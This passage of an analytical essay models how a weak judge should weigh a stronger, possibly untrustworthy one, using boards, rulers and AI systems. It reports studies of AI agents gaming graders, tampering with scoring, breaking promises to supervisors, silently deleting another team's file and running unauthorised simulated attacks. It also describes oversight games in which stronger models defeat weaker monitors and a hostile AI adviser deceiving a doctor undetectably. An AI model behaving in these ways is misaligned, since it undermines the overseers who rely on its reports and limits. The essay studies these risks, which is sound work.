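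The last column comes from asking when effective accuracy is at least as high as the weak judge's skill:

t·p_S + (1 − t)(1 − p_S) ≥ p_W

Solving for t gives

t ≥ (p_W + p_S − 1) / (2p_S − 1)

This threshold exceeds p_W by (1 − p_S)(2p_W − 1)/(2p_S − 1), which shrinks to zero as the strong judge becomes perfect, so the trust needed never falls below the weak judge's accuracy. A perfect judge's report is right exactly when the judge is sound, so choosing between the two judges then means comparing t with p_W. If trust is only .65, the strong judge should never overrule a weak judge that is right 70% of the time, even if the strong judge can always find the right answer.

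That floor assumes that an unsound judge always lies. If it answers at random instead, the trust needed to follow the strong judge is (2p_W − 1)/(2p_S − 1), which falls to .40 if the strong judge is perfectly skilled. At a trust of .65, the strong judge should then prevail once its skill passes about .81. So when trust is middling, more skill can justify following the strong judge only if we have some reason to think that an unsound judge would be careless and not hostile.

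### The weak judge's share of an estimate

When the judges estimate a quantity, such as the value of a rival firm, the weak judge's share shrinks more gradually. With independent errors and a possible bias in the strong judge's estimates, the weak judge's weight was (σ_S² + τ²)/(σ_W² + σ_S² + τ²). As the strong judge becomes more skilled, its random error σ_S goes to zero, but its bias doesn't. The weight approaches

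τ² / (τ² + σ_W²)

If the strong judge has a typical bias of $5 million and no random error, and the weak judge has a typical error of $10 million, the weak judge's weight is 25/125, or 20%. It was already 22% when the strong judge's random error was $2 million, so removing that error entirely lowers the weight by only about two percentage points. Including the weak judge at 20% still reduces the typical error to $4.5 million, from $5 million for the strong judge alone.

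If the two judges' random errors are correlated, the weak judge's weight can fall below zero and then rise again. The table's last column assumes a correlation of 0.6 and a smaller bias, typically $2 million, that the weak judge doesn't share.

| Strong judge's random error ($ million) | No bias, independent errors | Bias of 5, independent errors | Bias of 2, correlation .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .50 | .56 | .52 |
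| 5 | .20 | .33 | −.01 |
| 3 | .08 | .25 | −.06 |
| 1 | .01 | .21 | −.01 |
| 0 | 0 | .20 | .04 |

In the middle of the range, the weak judge mainly helps to correct the noise the two judges share, so its weight is negative. When the strong judge has no noise left, only its bias remains, and the weak judge's weight is positive again because it helps to correct that bias. The weight becomes negative only if the typical bias is less than ρσ_W/2, which is $3 million here.

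### Able or loyal

So far, trust has stayed the same as skill has risen, but political economists have studied a case where it falls. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler choosing a chief minister, or vizier, who may betray him. An able vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart, so he can better judge when betraying the ruler would benefit him. This makes competent viziers riskier, so rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, hire mediocre but loyal people instead. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

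Suppose one minister has a skill of .90 and a trust of .95, and another has a skill of .99 but a trust of only .85. The first gives the right advice with probability .860, and the second with probability .843. So the more skilled minister is the worse adviser, even before we count any extra harm that a disloyal one could do.

Effective accuracy stays the same as long as (2t − 1)(2p_S − 1) does, so we can calculate how much trust is worth giving up for more skill. If a judge has a skill of .90 and a trust of .95, raising its skill to .99 helps only if its trust stays above about .867. When skill is already near 1, very little trust is worth giving up. If a judge has a skill of .99 and a trust of .90, raising its skill to 1 helps only if its trust stays above .892.

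Skill may also make each betrayal more harmful, since an able enemy is better at finding the most damaging thing to recommend. Suppose right advice gains 1 unit, an honest mistake loses 1, and a successful lie loses 2 if it comes from the less able minister or 5 if it comes from the abler one. Over 100 decisions, the less able minister is worth 67.5 units and the abler one 9.2. If both had a trust of .95, the abler minister would be worth 68.4, barely more than the other, and would be worth less than the other if each of that minister's successful lies lost more than about 5.2 units.

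How far this carries over to other pairs of judges depends on why skill and loyalty conflict. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator can punish only if he survives, which limits what incentives can do. This argument is weaker for a board, which normally survives bad advice from its chief executive and can dismiss the executive afterwards. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, adds that subordinates differ in what they could do if the ruler fell. This applies to executives too, since the ablest can most easily find another job.

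Choosing loyalty also has drawbacks. In a later working paper, Egorov and Sonin describe a ruler whose repression reduces the threats against him but gives him more to lose, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence. They use this to explain disastrous decisions in regimes where better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop them. A ruler who considers only the risk of betrayal will therefore pick advisers who are too weak.

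### Whether abler AI models are less trustworthy

AI developers also need to know whether models become less trustworthy as they become more capable. The best controlled evidence that this can happen comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model when its output scores well with a grader. None of the versions had gone through safety training.

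The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. To separate the two, which usually coincide, they trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

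A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to side with the grader during training. Their behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

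In these versions, the training that builds skill also made good behaviour depend more on what the model expected to earn a reward. A single number for trust doesn't describe such a judge well, because the late version would look very honest to anyone who saw it only when it expected honesty to be rewarded. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect would remain after safety training.

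Tests of released models suggest the opposite. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

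OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. More skill doesn't have to mean more cheating. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of skill, because companies also change how they train their models between releases.

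Other evidence is mixed. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised simulated attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers conflicting studies. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while the SpecBench study found that more capable models cheat less. Rogero also reports that some models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

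A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may be unsound and see little to gain from cheating in the rest, so its cheating rate doesn't measure trust in the sense used here. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that cheating on small matters is a bad sign for large ones. That seems right, but good behaviour on small matters is weaker evidence of good behaviour on large ones, as it is with human advisers.

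These results don't support a general rule that trust rises or falls with capability, but they do make it unsafe to assume a new model deserves the same trust as its predecessor. If a new model's skill and trust are both .99, both judges should have to approve when the cost ratio is between about 21 and 116. If its trust is .85 instead, the range is 2.3 to 12.5.

### A weak judge that counts evidence twice

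Even an honest strong judge can make a weak one's decisions worse. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a person who combines an AI system's estimate with their own and makes the final decision. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but treats them as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. A doctor makes this mistake by treating an AI system's diagnosis as a second opinion on a test result when the system has already used that result.

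In the model, the world contains many small pieces of evidence, which Amin and colleagues call cues. The human has seen some of them and the AI has seen some, and each averages what it has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let b be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h the human's precision and a the AI's. The average squared error is then

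human alone: 1/(b + h)

AI alone: 1/(b + a)

human with AI advice: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

Without overlap, the advised human's error would be 1/T, lower than either of the others. Overlap adds the extra term, part of which comes from counting the shared cues twice.

Comparing the first and third lines shows when advice helps. After multiplying out, most terms cancel, and what remains is

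a > (b + h)(2λ − 1)

If the human already has less than half of the AI's evidence, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. With more overlap than that, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, because the human gains little new evidence and becomes too confident in the evidence they already had.

Comparing the second and third lines shows when the AI alone does better than the advised human. This happens when a exceeds

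[h − 2λb + √((h − 2λb)² + 8λh(b + h))] / (4λ)

The AI should decide alone only if it also does better than the human working without advice, which requires a > h. When overlap is high, this is the stricter condition.

The next table shows when advice helps and when the AI should decide alone. It covers three levels of overlap from Amin and colleagues' charts, assumes that b and h are equal, and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the human's.

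| Overlap | Advice helps the human above | AI should decide alone above |
|---|---|---|
| .45 | 0 | 1.55 |
| .67 | .68 | 1.10 |
| .85 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

As the gap widens at an overlap of .45, the best arrangement changes once, from a human advised by the AI to the AI alone. At .67, the human should decide without advice at first, then with it, and finally the AI should decide alone. At .85, advice starts to help only after the AI has become good enough to decide alone, so an advised human is never the best choice. When b and h are equal, this last pattern begins at an overlap of .75.

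Amin and colleagues conclude that an improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person if people don't get better at using it. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's would always gain from its advice, and the pair would do better than the AI alone as long as the person had any evidence that the AI lacked. The case for replacing the human therefore comes entirely from the human's failure to allow for this overlap, and training people to separate new evidence from old would postpone the point at which the AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

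The model assumes that the AI reports its evidence honestly. Without that assumption, replacing the human with the AI may never be right. Suppose the AI's estimate also contains an unknown bias with variance τ², and that the human gives it less weight accordingly. The formulas for the errors still hold, but the AI's precision becomes 1/(1/a + τ²), which can't exceed 1/τ² however much evidence it has. At an overlap of .45, a typical bias of more than about 80% of the human's typical error keeps the AI's precision below 1.55 times the human's, so an AI with that much possible bias should never decide alone.

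Amin and colleagues also give an example in which neither judge is very useful alone. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. After a single flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. Requiring both flags is the mutual veto again, and it helps here even though the judges are equally good and both honest.

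### Whether human–AI pairs beat their better member

Researchers call a pair complementary if it does better than either member would alone. In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a model for combining people's confidence with an AI's. According to Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives conditions under which a person and an AI do better together than several people or several AIs. But Byun and Wilder also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues as finding that experiments typically show no such benefit.

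The benefit is hard to get because, when only one judge is right, it is usually the strong one. Suppose the pair always accepts an answer on which both judges agree. It then beats the strong judge only if it sides with the weak judge correctly in more cases than it does so wrongly. In the running example, only the weak judge is right in 7.6% of cases and only the strong judge in 26.8%. If the pair sides with the weak judge in half of the first group, it must do so in less than about 14% of the second to beat the strong judge.

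If we trusted the strong judge completely, the weak judge alone would be right in 0.7% of cases. To recover half of those without doing worse than the strong judge alone, the pair could wrongly overrule the strong judge in only about 1.2% of the cases where only the strong judge is right. So the wider the gap, the better the weak judge has to be at spotting the rare cases where the strong judge is wrong. With trust at .90, the limit never falls below about 13%, because the strong judge's lies would still cause errors that a weaker judge might catch.

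In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) likewise find that a pair's success depends on whether either member can spot and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they find what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the AI can discourage people from correcting it. Some of this reluctance may be sensible, since most corrections of a much better judge are mistakes, but it means the human check can disappear just as the AI becomes hardest to replace.

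Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much accuracy people and an AI model could gain by combining their judgements when the capability gap is small. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three people, using their most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

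None of their methods came close to that consistently. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The confidence measures didn't separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

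Giving people AI help before they answered made them less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, even though their overall accuracy barely changed or rose. When people saw three candidate answers from the AI, their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, which split each question into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 36.2% to 21.8%. For someone who needs a check on the AI, accuracy on its mistakes matters more than overall accuracy.

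The two sources were almost equally accurate partly because Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which AI models already did very well, so the possible gain of nearly 13 percentage points doesn't apply to tasks with a wide capability gap. The gain can't exceed the better judge's error rate, so for an honest judge with a skill of .99, it is at most one percentage point.

Byun and Wilder ask what a person can count on without knowing how good the AI is. They look for a way of using the AI's estimate that never makes the person's own estimate worse on average and sometimes improves it. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. Let γ be the highest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors, and let R² be the share of the variation in the human's estimates that the truth accounts for. Such a way exists if and only if

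γ < δ(1 − R²)

If R² is .5, the shared error must be less than half of δ, and if R² is .9, it must be less than a tenth of δ. So the better the human is, the less the errors can overlap. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any δ above zero is enough. But Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to look for things that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

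The guarantee also requires the AI's estimate to be positively related to the truth in every case the person considers possible. If the person thinks the AI might always lie, this condition fails, however skilled the AI is. The person can still gain on average if their trust in the AI is high enough, but the gain is no longer guaranteed.

### Catching a dishonest system

The calculations so far assume that the weak judge rejects 70% of bad proposals, even when a much more capable judge is trying to get them through. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how such success rates change as the capability gap grows. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it.

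They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseen system's rating in a game is higher than the overseer's by D points, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The overseer's chance of winning is 50% when the two sides' ratings are equal, 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. A gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller rating gap in a particular game. In the debate game, the overseer's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. In a game about finding hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the overseen side more than the overseer.

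Engels and colleagues also considered crossing a wide gap in steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so more steps aren't always better. Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points, ability counts equally for both sides, and the game gives overseers a 300-point head start. The whole process then succeeds 36% of the time with one step, 41% with two and 33% with four. Without the head start, it succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

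With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated the success rate at a general gap of 400 points as follows.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They cover only the case where the strong judge is unsound, because in these games it always works against the overseer. The games are simple compared with real oversight, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so how success changes with the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

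The weak judge's veto could therefore lose its value even if trust stays at .90. Suppose the cost ratio is 10 and the weak judge still handles honest proposals as well as before but catches fewer lies. If it catches 70% of the bad proposals that an unsound strong judge recommends, requiring both approvals yields 15.0 units per 100 proposals. If it catches less than about 40%, rejecting everything would be better. Below about 21%, the veto does worse than letting the strong judge decide alone, because the good proposals it blocks are worth more than the losses it prevents.

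## When the strong judge answers strategically

In the calculations so far, the strong judge's reports haven't depended on how much weight they receive. An unsound judge that inverts its answers would do so at any weight. But an executive who knows the directors give a valuation only half the weight can exaggerate twice as much.

### Exaggerating to cancel a discount

Suppose both judges estimate a quantity, and let w now be the strong judge's share of the weight, leaving 1 − w for the weak judge. The strong judge wants the combined estimate to come out too high by b. It can't predict exactly what the weak judge will say, but expects it to be right on average. If the strong judge adds x to its own estimate, the combined estimate rises by wx. To make this equal b, it sets

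x = b / w

An executive who wants a valuation to be $5 million too high adds $10 million if the report has a weight of 50%, and $50 million if it has a weight of 10%. The combined valuation is $5 million too high on average in both cases. With independent random errors, its mean squared error is

b² + w²σ_S² + (1 − w)²σ_W²

The weight affects only the random errors, so lowering it does nothing about the bias.

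In the earlier valuation example with a typical bias of $5 million, giving the weak judge its best weight of 22% gave a typical combined error of $4.7 million. If the executive knows that weight and adjusts for it, the error rises to $5.7 million, which is worse than the $5.4 million from following the executive alone. The best weight for the weak judge then falls back to 4%, the same as if we trusted the executive completely.

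This argument relies on the strong judge being able to make its reports as extreme as it likes. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 100, the strong judge has a weight of 10%, and it wants the outcome to be 10 higher. It would need to add 100 to the value it finds, so it reports 100 whatever that value is. If all true values are equally likely, the average bias falls from 10 to 5, but the report no longer contains any information.

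The argument also assumes that the weak judge is right on average. If the directors usually guess $3 million too low and the executive knows it, the executive will add enough to offset that too. Deliberately guessing low therefore protects the directors only if the executive doesn't expect it.

If the directors instead worked out the exaggeration and subtracted it, the executive would have a reason to exaggerate further by the same amount, and the directors could not safely believe any exact figure.

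### Why only coarse advice is credible

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what an adviser can still communicate when the listener understands the adviser's motives. Their answer is that the adviser reports only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

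Suppose a board must decide how much to spend on a project. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. The executive knows the right amount but always wants to spend $10 million more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount it wants. If we measure money in units of $100 million, the right amount θ lies between 0 and 1, and the executive's bias b is 0.1.

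If the directors believed exact figures, the executive would add $10 million to every one. But suppose the executive can say only "low" or "high", and the directors respond by spending $15 million or $65 million, respectively. Exaggerating now raises spending by $50 million, which is often more than the executive wants. If the right amount is $25 million, the executive wants $35 million, which is closer to $15 million than to $65 million, so the executive truthfully says "low".

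The directors respond to each message with the midpoint of its range. At the boundary between two ranges, the executive must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L₁ and the upper one L₂, the midpoints are L₁/2 below the boundary and L₂/2 above it. The point halfway between them is (L₂ − L₁)/4 above the boundary, and the executive is indifferent only if this equals b. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

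If there are N ranges, their lengths add up to 1 only if the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This must be positive, so the number of messages has to satisfy

2bN(N − 1) < 1

At b = .1, at most two messages are possible. The ranges have lengths .3 and .7, so "low" means less than $30 million and "high" means more. Even a bias of $1 million allows at most seven messages.

When the amount is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, choosing the midpoint gives an average squared error of L²/12. The right amount falls in that range with probability L. The board's expected loss is therefore

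(.3³ + .7³) / 12 ≈ .031

This corresponds to a typical error of $17.6 million. Without advice, the board would spend $50 million every time and have a typical error of $28.9 million. These figures assume that the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement. There is always another arrangement in which the board ignores the executive, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

Some chance that the adviser wants the same thing as the listener isn't enough to make the advice exact. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) reports that Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied this case and found that the messages were still coarse.

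### Handing over the decision

If the board lets the executive choose the amount, the executive always spends $10 million too much. The loss is b² = .010, about a third of the loss with advice. Wouter Dessein made this comparison in 2002. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, summarise his finding that full delegation does better than asking for advice if the bias is known and small enough compared with the manager's uncertainty.

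The reason is that a small bias distorts advice much more than it distorts decisions. With N messages, the loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With at least two messages, the second term is at least b², so delegation does better in this model whenever advice can carry any information. As the bias shrinks, the loss from advice falls roughly in proportion to b, while the loss from delegation falls in proportion to b². At a bias of $1 million, the loss from advice is about 33 times the loss from delegation.

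Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's result doesn't always hold if the adviser's private information also determines how much the two sides' interests differ. They tested such a case in a laboratory. A manager chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of those situations both preferred the same project, and in the fourth they disagreed.

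Managers could ask the worker for advice or delegate the choice to the worker, with or without excluding some projects. Under the payoffs in the experiment, a manager who delegated should have allowed all three projects if the chance of shared interests was above 70%. Between about 52% and 70%, the manager should have excluded the project the worker preferred when their interests conflicted. Below 52%, the manager should have left the worker no choice.

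When managers delegated, they imposed tighter limits as interests diverged. But they often preferred to keep the decision and ask for advice, and this preference was not clearly related to how closely interests aligned. Advice was also more informative than the simplest theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and mainly distorted it when they conflicted. So the case for delegation is weaker when conflicts arise only in particular situations than when the adviser always wants a little more.

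### A weaker judge should tolerate more bias

The weak judge may have an estimate of its own, with an error variance of σ_W². If the strong judge knows the right answer, the weak judge should delegate when

b² < σ_W²

If the strong judge also makes random errors, the condition is b² + σ_S² < σ_W². For example, if an executive's random error is typically $2 million and the directors' valuations are typically off by $10 million, the directors should let the executive decide when the executive's bias is below about $9.8 million. If the directors are typically off by $20 million, the limit is about $19.9 million.

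A less skilled weak judge can tolerate more bias from the strong judge because it makes worse decisions when it keeps control, even though it is also less able to notice abuse. The tolerable bias also rises with the strong judge's skill, but it never exceeds the weak judge's own typical error.

The rule depends on estimating the strong judge's bias correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people project human preferences, and their own, onto AI systems, and models how this distorts their decisions to delegate. Someone who underestimates the bias by half will sometimes delegate to a judge whose bias is nearly twice the tolerable level. The squared error is then almost four times that of the weak judge deciding alone.

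### Limits on discretion

A board can keep partial control by letting the executive spend any amount up to a limit. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) traces this idea to Holmström (1977, 1984), who proved that a best set of permitted decisions exists. Melumad and Shibano (1991) then worked out that set for the case in which every amount is equally likely to be the right one.

Full delegation is never best in this model, because the executive would sometimes spend more than $100 million, which is never the right amount. Suppose the board sets a limit of ā. If the right amount is below ā − b, the executive overspends by b, which contributes (ā − b)b² to the expected loss. If the right amount is higher than ā − b, the executive spends exactly ā, which contributes ((1 − ā)³ + b³)/3.

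As the limit rises, the first contribution grows at a rate of b² and the second shrinks at a rate of (1 − ā)². These rates are equal at ā = 1 − b, or $90 million in the example. The limit applies when the right amount is between $80 million and $100 million, and the average over that range is $90 million. So whenever the executive asks for the maximum, the board spends what it would have chosen itself if it knew only that the executive wanted at least that much.

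The loss at this limit is .8 × .01 + .002/3, or about .0087. In general it is b² − 4b³/3. The table compares this loss with the losses under the other arrangements.

| Bias (b) | Possible messages | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 7 | .0033 | .0001 | .0001 |
| .05 | 3 | .0159 | .0025 | .0023 |
| .10 | 2 | .0308 | .0100 | .0087 |
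| .20 | 2 | .0608 | .0400 | .0293 |
| .30 | 1 | .0833 | .0900 | .0540 |
| .40 | 1 | .0833 | .1600 | .0747 |
| .50 | 1 | .0833 | .2500 | .0833 |

When only one message is possible, advice carries no information. Full delegation is worse than ignoring the executive once the bias passes about .29, but delegation with a spending limit is better than ignoring the executive until the bias reaches .50. At that point the limit is $50 million and the executive always spends all of it.

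A weak judge with some knowledge of its own can use it to set the limit. Suppose the directors can narrow the right amount down to a range $30 million wide, with every amount in it equally likely. If they decide alone, they choose the middle and are typically off by $8.7 million, compared with $10 million under full delegation. If they instead set a limit $10 million below the top of the range and let the executive choose within it, the typical error falls to $7.5 million. The executive can't cancel a limit by exaggerating, as it could a fixed weight in an average. The directors should leave no discretion only when the range is $20 million wide or less.

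The best limit also depends on which amounts are likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) show in the published version of *Relational Delegation* that for small biases an upper limit is best under any smooth distribution. But if the right amount is usually close to zero, averaging about $5 million, and the executive always wants $10 million more, the board does better to fix the amount itself. Their *Optimal delegation* (2008) gives conditions under which the best set of permitted choices is an unbroken range, and these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

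Delegation works only if the weak judge keeps its promise not to interfere. When the executive chooses $50 million, the directors can infer that the right amount is $40 million, and they will be tempted to cut the spending. An executive who expects the cut will ask for more, and the board will again get only coarse advice.

Alonso and Matouschek show how repeated decisions can make the promise credible. If the board breaks it once, later executives stop trusting the board and give only coarse advice. In the example, the board gains at most b², or .010, by breaking the promise, and then loses .0308 − .0087, or about .022, in every later decision. The board should therefore keep its promise if it values each decision at least 31% as much as the one before. A less patient board can offer only a short menu of amounts.

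### When the size or direction of the bias is unknown

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this model to AI systems whose aims and abilities are uncertain. If the bias is upwards but its size is unknown, and the system is able to reach the limit, the best single limit is

1 − √(average of b²)

This calculation uses the root mean square of the possible biases, which is larger than their average whenever the bias is uncertain. If the bias is certainly $10 million, the limit should be $90 million. If it is equally likely to be zero or $20 million, the average is the same but the limit should be about $86 million. Using $90 million in the second case would raise the loss only slightly, from .0154 to .0157.

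The average of b² equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. A developer can therefore justify a looser limit by making a system less biased on average or by learning more precisely how biased it is.

Uncertainty about direction is easier to handle. Suppose the executive's bias is $10 million, but the board doesn't know whether it is upward or downward. The board can allow any amount from $10 million to $90 million. An executive who wants too much never asks for less than $10 million, so the lower limit constrains only one who wants too little. The upper limit likewise constrains only one who wants too much. The expected loss is .0087, the same as if the board knew the direction.

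He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a board that doesn't know how likely different amounts are and wants to minimize its worst-case loss. With fixed limits, the smallest worst-case loss it can guarantee is b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Full delegation achieves b², and so does an upper limit of 1 − b as long as b is at most .5. A board that isn't sure of its assumptions about likely amounts can therefore set that limit without increasing its worst-case loss.

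Choosing the limits at random can improve the guarantee. At b = .5, the best random rule reduces the worst-case expected loss from .25 to about .17. It always allows one low default amount, forbids amounts just above it, and sometimes also allows a higher range. The gap discourages the executive from leaving the default when the right amount is low. But at b = .1, the improvement is only about one part in 10,000. A board that knows only the largest possible bias can still get the best guarantee by using the rule designed for that bias.

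Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak overseer that can set a strong system's rewards instead of its limits. With a suitable set of reward schedules to choose from, the overseer can get the strong system to take the right action every time, even if the overseer has an unknown bias. Developers can try this with AI systems more easily than boards can with executives, because increasing a system's training reward needn't cost money. But the overseer in this model can observe the strong system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, while in the two-judge problem we are unsure of that bias.

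### An adviser that may be an enemy

A constant bias is a mild form of misalignment, because the strong judge still wants to spend more when more is needed. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI adviser that either shares the decision maker's aims or wants the opposite. A doctor knows what share of patients need a treatment but not which ones. The doctor gives the AI some patient characteristics and asks how they relate to the need for treatment. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, and treating one who doesn't loses 1.

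The AI can lie, but its answer must match what the doctor already knows. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the doctor provides a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and an honest AI reports this, which gains .4 per patient. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the doctor can't detect the lie. The doctor then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses .6.

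The doctor can limit the damage by choosing a characteristic that separates slightly less than 20% of patients from the rest. To get the larger group treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of that group needs treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, so the doctor would know the claim is false. The AI can therefore mislead the doctor only about the smaller group, and the doctor can gain or lose at most about .2 from the AI's claims.

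If we weight the best case by the trust t and the worst case by 1 − t, the doctor should provide the more informative characteristic when t is above two-thirds and the rarer one when t is between one-half and two-thirds. Below one-half, the doctor should give the AI no influence. The middle option, providing the rarer characteristic, exists only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the best choice switches directly from full use of the AI to none, as it did with two yes-or-no votes.

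All these remedies require the weak judge to control what the strong one may do or see. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that an organisation using a commercial AI system can't loosen the limits set by the vendor.

### Expertise that a recommendation doesn't reveal

In the spending example, once the directors know how much the executive wants to spend, they can subtract $10 million to get the right amount. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, objects that expertise is rarely this simple. In the standard models, expertise is knowledge of a single piece of information, so one recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. A ruler who learns which tax the minister prefers, and even how it would benefit the minister's friends, still doesn't know which tax would be best for the country.

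Callander's alternative treats the results of different options as a random path. In Aybas and Callander's version, the options lie along a line that starts at the status quo. Each step lowers the outcome by μ on average, but the actual change is random, with variance σ². The weak judge wants an outcome of 0, and the strong judge wants b. Only the strong judge knows the path, and the strong judge recommends the first option whose outcome is b.

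The weak judge knows that this option favours the strong judge. It can go x steps further in the hope of getting closer to 0, but its expected loss is then

(b − μx)² + σ²x

The first term falls as the expected outcome improves, while the second rises because the result becomes less certain. At x = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 2bμ and rises at a rate of σ². If there is no limit to how far the options extend, the weak judge should therefore accept the recommendation when

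b ≤ σ²/(2μ)

Suppose b is 10 and μ is 1. If σ² is 30, the threshold is 15, so the weak judge should accept an outcome of 10 even though it knows better options exist. If σ² is 8, the threshold is 4, so the weak judge should go six steps further. This lowers the expected outcome from 10 to 4 and the expected loss from 100 to 64. With no randomness, ten more steps would reduce the loss to zero.

Complexity therefore limits how much bias the weak judge can correct, even when it knows the exact size of the bias. But a strong judge that expects a correction will adjust its recommendation to offset it, and precise advice breaks down as in Crawford and Sobel's model. If the issue is complex enough, the strong judge doesn't need to disguise its recommendation, because the weak judge has no reason to override it. The loss is b², the same as under full delegation, but the weak judge doesn't have to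 promise not to interfere. Callander's model predicts that only sufficiently complex issues can be delegated.

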